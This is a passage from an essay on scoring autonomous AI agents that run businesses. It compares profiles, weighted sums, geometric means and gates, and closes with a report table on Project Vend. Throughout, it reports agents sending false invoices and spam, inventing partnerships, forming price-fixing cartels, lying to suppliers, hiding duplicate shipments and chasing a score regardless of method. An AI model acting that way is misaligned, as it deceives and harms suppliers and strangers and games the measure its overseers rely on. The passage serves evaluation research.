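| Village agents' outreach emails | A few dozen | False claims about partnerships and the popularity of a game | The team changed the agents' guidance, which doesn't help people already misled |

The ledger should have a separate column for harm that the experimenters prevented. Nobody paid Qwen's invoices, but that may be because Bottleneck Labs voided them quickly. An owner who leaves the agent unattended can't count on the same outcome.

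Evaluators can measure recurring misconduct by the share of runs in which it occurs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations. With 12 runs, the 95% interval is about 47% to 91%, which is wide but enough to show that the cartels were not a rare event. Counting every message about prices instead would give one cartel that exchanged many messages more weight than several that exchanged few.

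Complaints are a poor measure of harm because most people annoyed by an email simply delete it. Bottleneck Labs learned of the trouble from replies such as "stop spamming me" and from one job seeker's public thread, but these don't show how the other recipients felt. Praise can also mislead. One programmer posted that he found Qwen's audit useful, but Qwen had given it to him free in exchange for the post.

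The evaluator can find out more by writing to a random sample of the people affected. Suppose someone on the evaluator's team contacts 60 recipients and 24 reply, of whom 18 (75%) say the agent's email was unwelcome. If none of the 36 who didn't reply minded the email, the true share in the sample is 30%, and if all of them did, it is 90%. This range is wide, but it rules out the claim that the emails bothered almost nobody.

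Another unwanted email is a small harm, so the message should be short, come from a named person, correct any false claim, and not be followed by reminders. Sampling is the wrong approach when people could lose money, so everyone who received a false invoice needs to be told that they owe nothing. For a partnership that may be invented, one message to the supposed partner is enough to check whether the partnership exists.

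### Four ways to combine measures

Once the numbers are sound, the evaluator can publish them side by side or combine them.

| Method | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | None; each measure has its own line | Readers have to weigh the measures themselves |
| Weighted sum | Multiply each score by its weight, then add | A high score on one measure can make up for a terrible one on another |
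| Geometric mean | Multiply the n scores and take the nth root | It can't handle negative scores, and one zero makes the total zero |
| Gate | Void or cap the score if the agent breaks a condition | A tiny difference at the threshold can decide everything |

Suppose two agents each run a shop for a month. Agent A earns $900 and Agent B earns $500, and earnings are scaled so that $1,000 counts as 1. A keeps 40% of its commitments and B keeps 80%. Autonomy is the share of days without human intervention, which is 50% for A and 70% for B.

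| | Profit | Commitments | Autonomy | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

With the first set of weights, the calculation is:

- A: 0.6×0.9 + 0.2×0.4 + 0.2×0.5 = 0.72
- B: 0.6×0.5 + 0.2×0.8 + 0.2×0.7 = 0.60

A wins clearly when profit gets most of the weight, and B wins when all three measures count equally. Nothing about the agents has changed. If w is the weight on profit and the other two measures share the rest equally, A's lead is:

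0.4w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.7w − 0.3

A scores higher than B when the weight on profit, w, is above 3/7, or about 0.43. This threshold is more useful than either total because readers can decide whether profit deserves more than 43% of the weight. If every set of three weights were equally reasonable, A would score higher with about a third of them and B with the rest.

The scale matters as much as the weights. If a profit of $2,000 rather than $1,000 counts as 1, the profit scores fall to 0.45 and 0.25. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, both agents then score exactly 0.45, so A no longer leads. An evaluator could therefore decide the winner by choosing the scale, without visibly changing the weights.

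The weights are easier to judge when expressed as a trade. On the original scale, keeping ten percentage points more of its commitments adds 0.02 to an agent's score (0.2 × 0.1), the same as an extra $33 of profit. An owner who would give up more than $33 to have those commitments kept should put more weight on commitments.

With equal weights, the geometric mean is 0.56 for A and 0.65 for B. Both are lower than the agents' ordinary averages, and A's drops more because its results are less even. Changing the top of the profit scale can't reverse B's lead, since it multiplies both agents' totals by the same factor. But weighting profit at 0.6 and the other measures at 0.2 each puts A ahead, by 0.68 to 0.59. The method doesn't work for most of the real shops, because they made losses.

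A gate that requires an agent to keep at least half its commitments would void A's score, so B would win under any weights. But if A kept 14 of 35 commitments (40%), the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 56%, so A might well pass in another month. Gates work better for acts that should never happen, such as billing strangers, than for rates estimated from a few dozen cases.

### One score or several

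An owner with one shop has to choose one agent, so if nobody states how to weight the measures, the owner will still weight them, probably without noticing. A single score makes the weights explicit, so critics can object to them. It also limits selective reporting, as naming one primary measure in advance does. With a single score, agents also know exactly what to optimise for, which Andon Labs gives as a reason for scoring Vending-Bench 2 by the final balance alone.

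The clarity of a single score is also a danger, as Opus 4.6 demonstrated. The agent puts all its effort into raising the score, and the score doesn't show how the agent did it. Among the three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol had the highest average balance, at $14,428, followed by Grok 4.7 at $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 at $9,235. Their conduct, as Andon Labs describes it, is harder to rank. All three lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but refused refunds to customers.

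To turn this into one number, an evaluator would have to put a dollar value on a lie, and a supplier and a shop owner would choose very different values. A single score also gives a developer little help, because two agents that both score 0.60 may need different repairs, one to its pricing and the other to its memory for promises.

Sometimes a profile is enough to choose between agents without weighting the measures. GPT-6 Sol earned more than Opus 5.5 and cost less to run ($104 in model fees per simulated year against $476), so it is the better choice on those two measures whatever their weights. Choosing between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is harder, because Astra earned $15,515 and never lied but cost $810. Subtracting the fees from the balances would be a mistake, since only the fees are real money.

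The case for a profile is stronger overall, because readers can calculate any composite from it but can't recover the separate scores from a composite. A composite is worth adding when someone has a specific decision to make, provided the weights and scales are fixed before the run and the switch point is printed beside the total.

### Subtracting harm or gating on it

The same disagreement becomes stronger when one of the measures is harm. An evaluator can put a price on each harm and subtract it from the agent's profit, or void the result if certain harms occur.

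Subtracting penalties from the score is proportionate. One stray email to a stranger does very little harm, and it would be odd to discard a month of good work because of it. Subtraction also rewards partial improvement, since an agent that halves its spam gets a better score, while a gate gives no credit for this. Worse, once an agent has broken a gate, further violations can't lower its score, so the gate gives it no reason to stop.

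But someone has to choose the prices, and the result can depend on a guess, such as how long a person spends on a spam email. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 and sends 2,797 unwanted emails, the total for all seven Bottleneck agents. If each email wastes 30 seconds of a person's time, valued at $20 an hour, the harm comes to about $466 and the agent has a surplus of $534. If each wastes two minutes, the harm comes to about $1,865 and the agent has a deficit of $865.

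Subtraction is also a poor way to account for fraud. Qwen's 50 invoices averaged $247. If two people had each paid that amount by mistake, the agent would have gained $494 and they would have lost $494. Subtracting their loss from its gain gives zero, the same score as an agent that never billed anyone. The two people would have reason to object to that score, since they would have lost money and would get no share of the profit from the rest of the run.

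An agent is more likely to break a gate in a longer run. If it has a 1% chance of breaking a gate each day, it has a 74% chance of getting through 30 days without breaking one, but only a 40% chance of getting through 90. Comparisons therefore need runs of equal length and equally careful reading of the logs.

Another objection is that, in a simulation, voiding an agent's score for lying could punish good play rather than bad character. In Futurism's report, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, says that models now have a good grasp of their situation. An agent might recognise that its suppliers are fictional and lie to them as a player would bluff in a card game, particularly if its instructions reward only money. The evaluator can avoid this problem by forbidding, in the instructions, any conduct that voids the score. An agent that lies after being told not to has disobeyed, whether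 or not it believes the supplier is real.

It is best to subtract some harms from the score and treat others as gates, which void the score. Wasted minutes, late replies and small repairable losses have a plausible price, so the evaluator can subtract them. False invoices, invented partnerships and other deliberate deception should be gates, because no amount of profit makes them acceptable to the people deceived. The evaluator should still report the voided score, clearly marked, so readers can see how much the agent stood to gain by breaking the rule.

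### A one-page report for Project Vend

The second phase of Project Vend is one of the better-documented long runs. The table below fills in a standard report using the account Anthropic published on 18 December 2025.

| Item | Published | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run a profitable office shop | Full text of the revised instructions |
| Agents | Claudius on Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5; Seymour Cash as chief executive, on the same model; Clothius for merchandise | Which model ran Clothius |
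| Exposure | Several months in San Francisco, New York and London | Active hours; total number of sales |
| Main result | Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared | Total profit, stated as a figure |
| Cost boundary | Nothing | Whether profit includes model usage, staff time and the laser engraver that Andon Labs bought |
| Data source | Charts and excerpts from messages | Whether the figures come from payment records |
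| Substitution | Discounts down about 80%, free items halved, refunds tripled, store credits doubled | Number and dollar value of each |
| Time to first serious failure | Several incidents, without dates | Dates; a severity threshold |
| Human interventions | "A great deal of human support", with examples | Number of interventions; hours of help |
| Commitments kept | Nothing | Number made, due and kept |
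| Error recovery | Seymour Cash cancelled an illegal contract to buy onions after an employee's warning | Errors that the agents repaired without help |
| Harm to outsiders | No ledger; customers were mostly Anthropic staff | Effects on suppliers |
| Gates | None | Whether any act would have voided the result |
| Comparison | The first phase, with an older model, fewer tools and different instructions | A run in which only one of these changed |
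| Composite score | None | Not applicable |

A composite score would be guesswork here, because Anthropic didn't report the number of commitments or interventions, or say which costs it counted when calculating profit. Anthropic was describing an informal experiment, so these gaps are no sign of concealment, but they limit what a shop owner can conclude from the improved margins.

Most of the gaps would be easy to fill. The payment system should already hold the sales, refunds and store credits, and the agents' Slack messages would supply most of the commitments and corrections. The most valuable addition would be the weekly dollar value of all concessions before and after Seymour Cash took over, because it would help test Anthropic's suspicion that the shop began to make money in spite of its chief executive.
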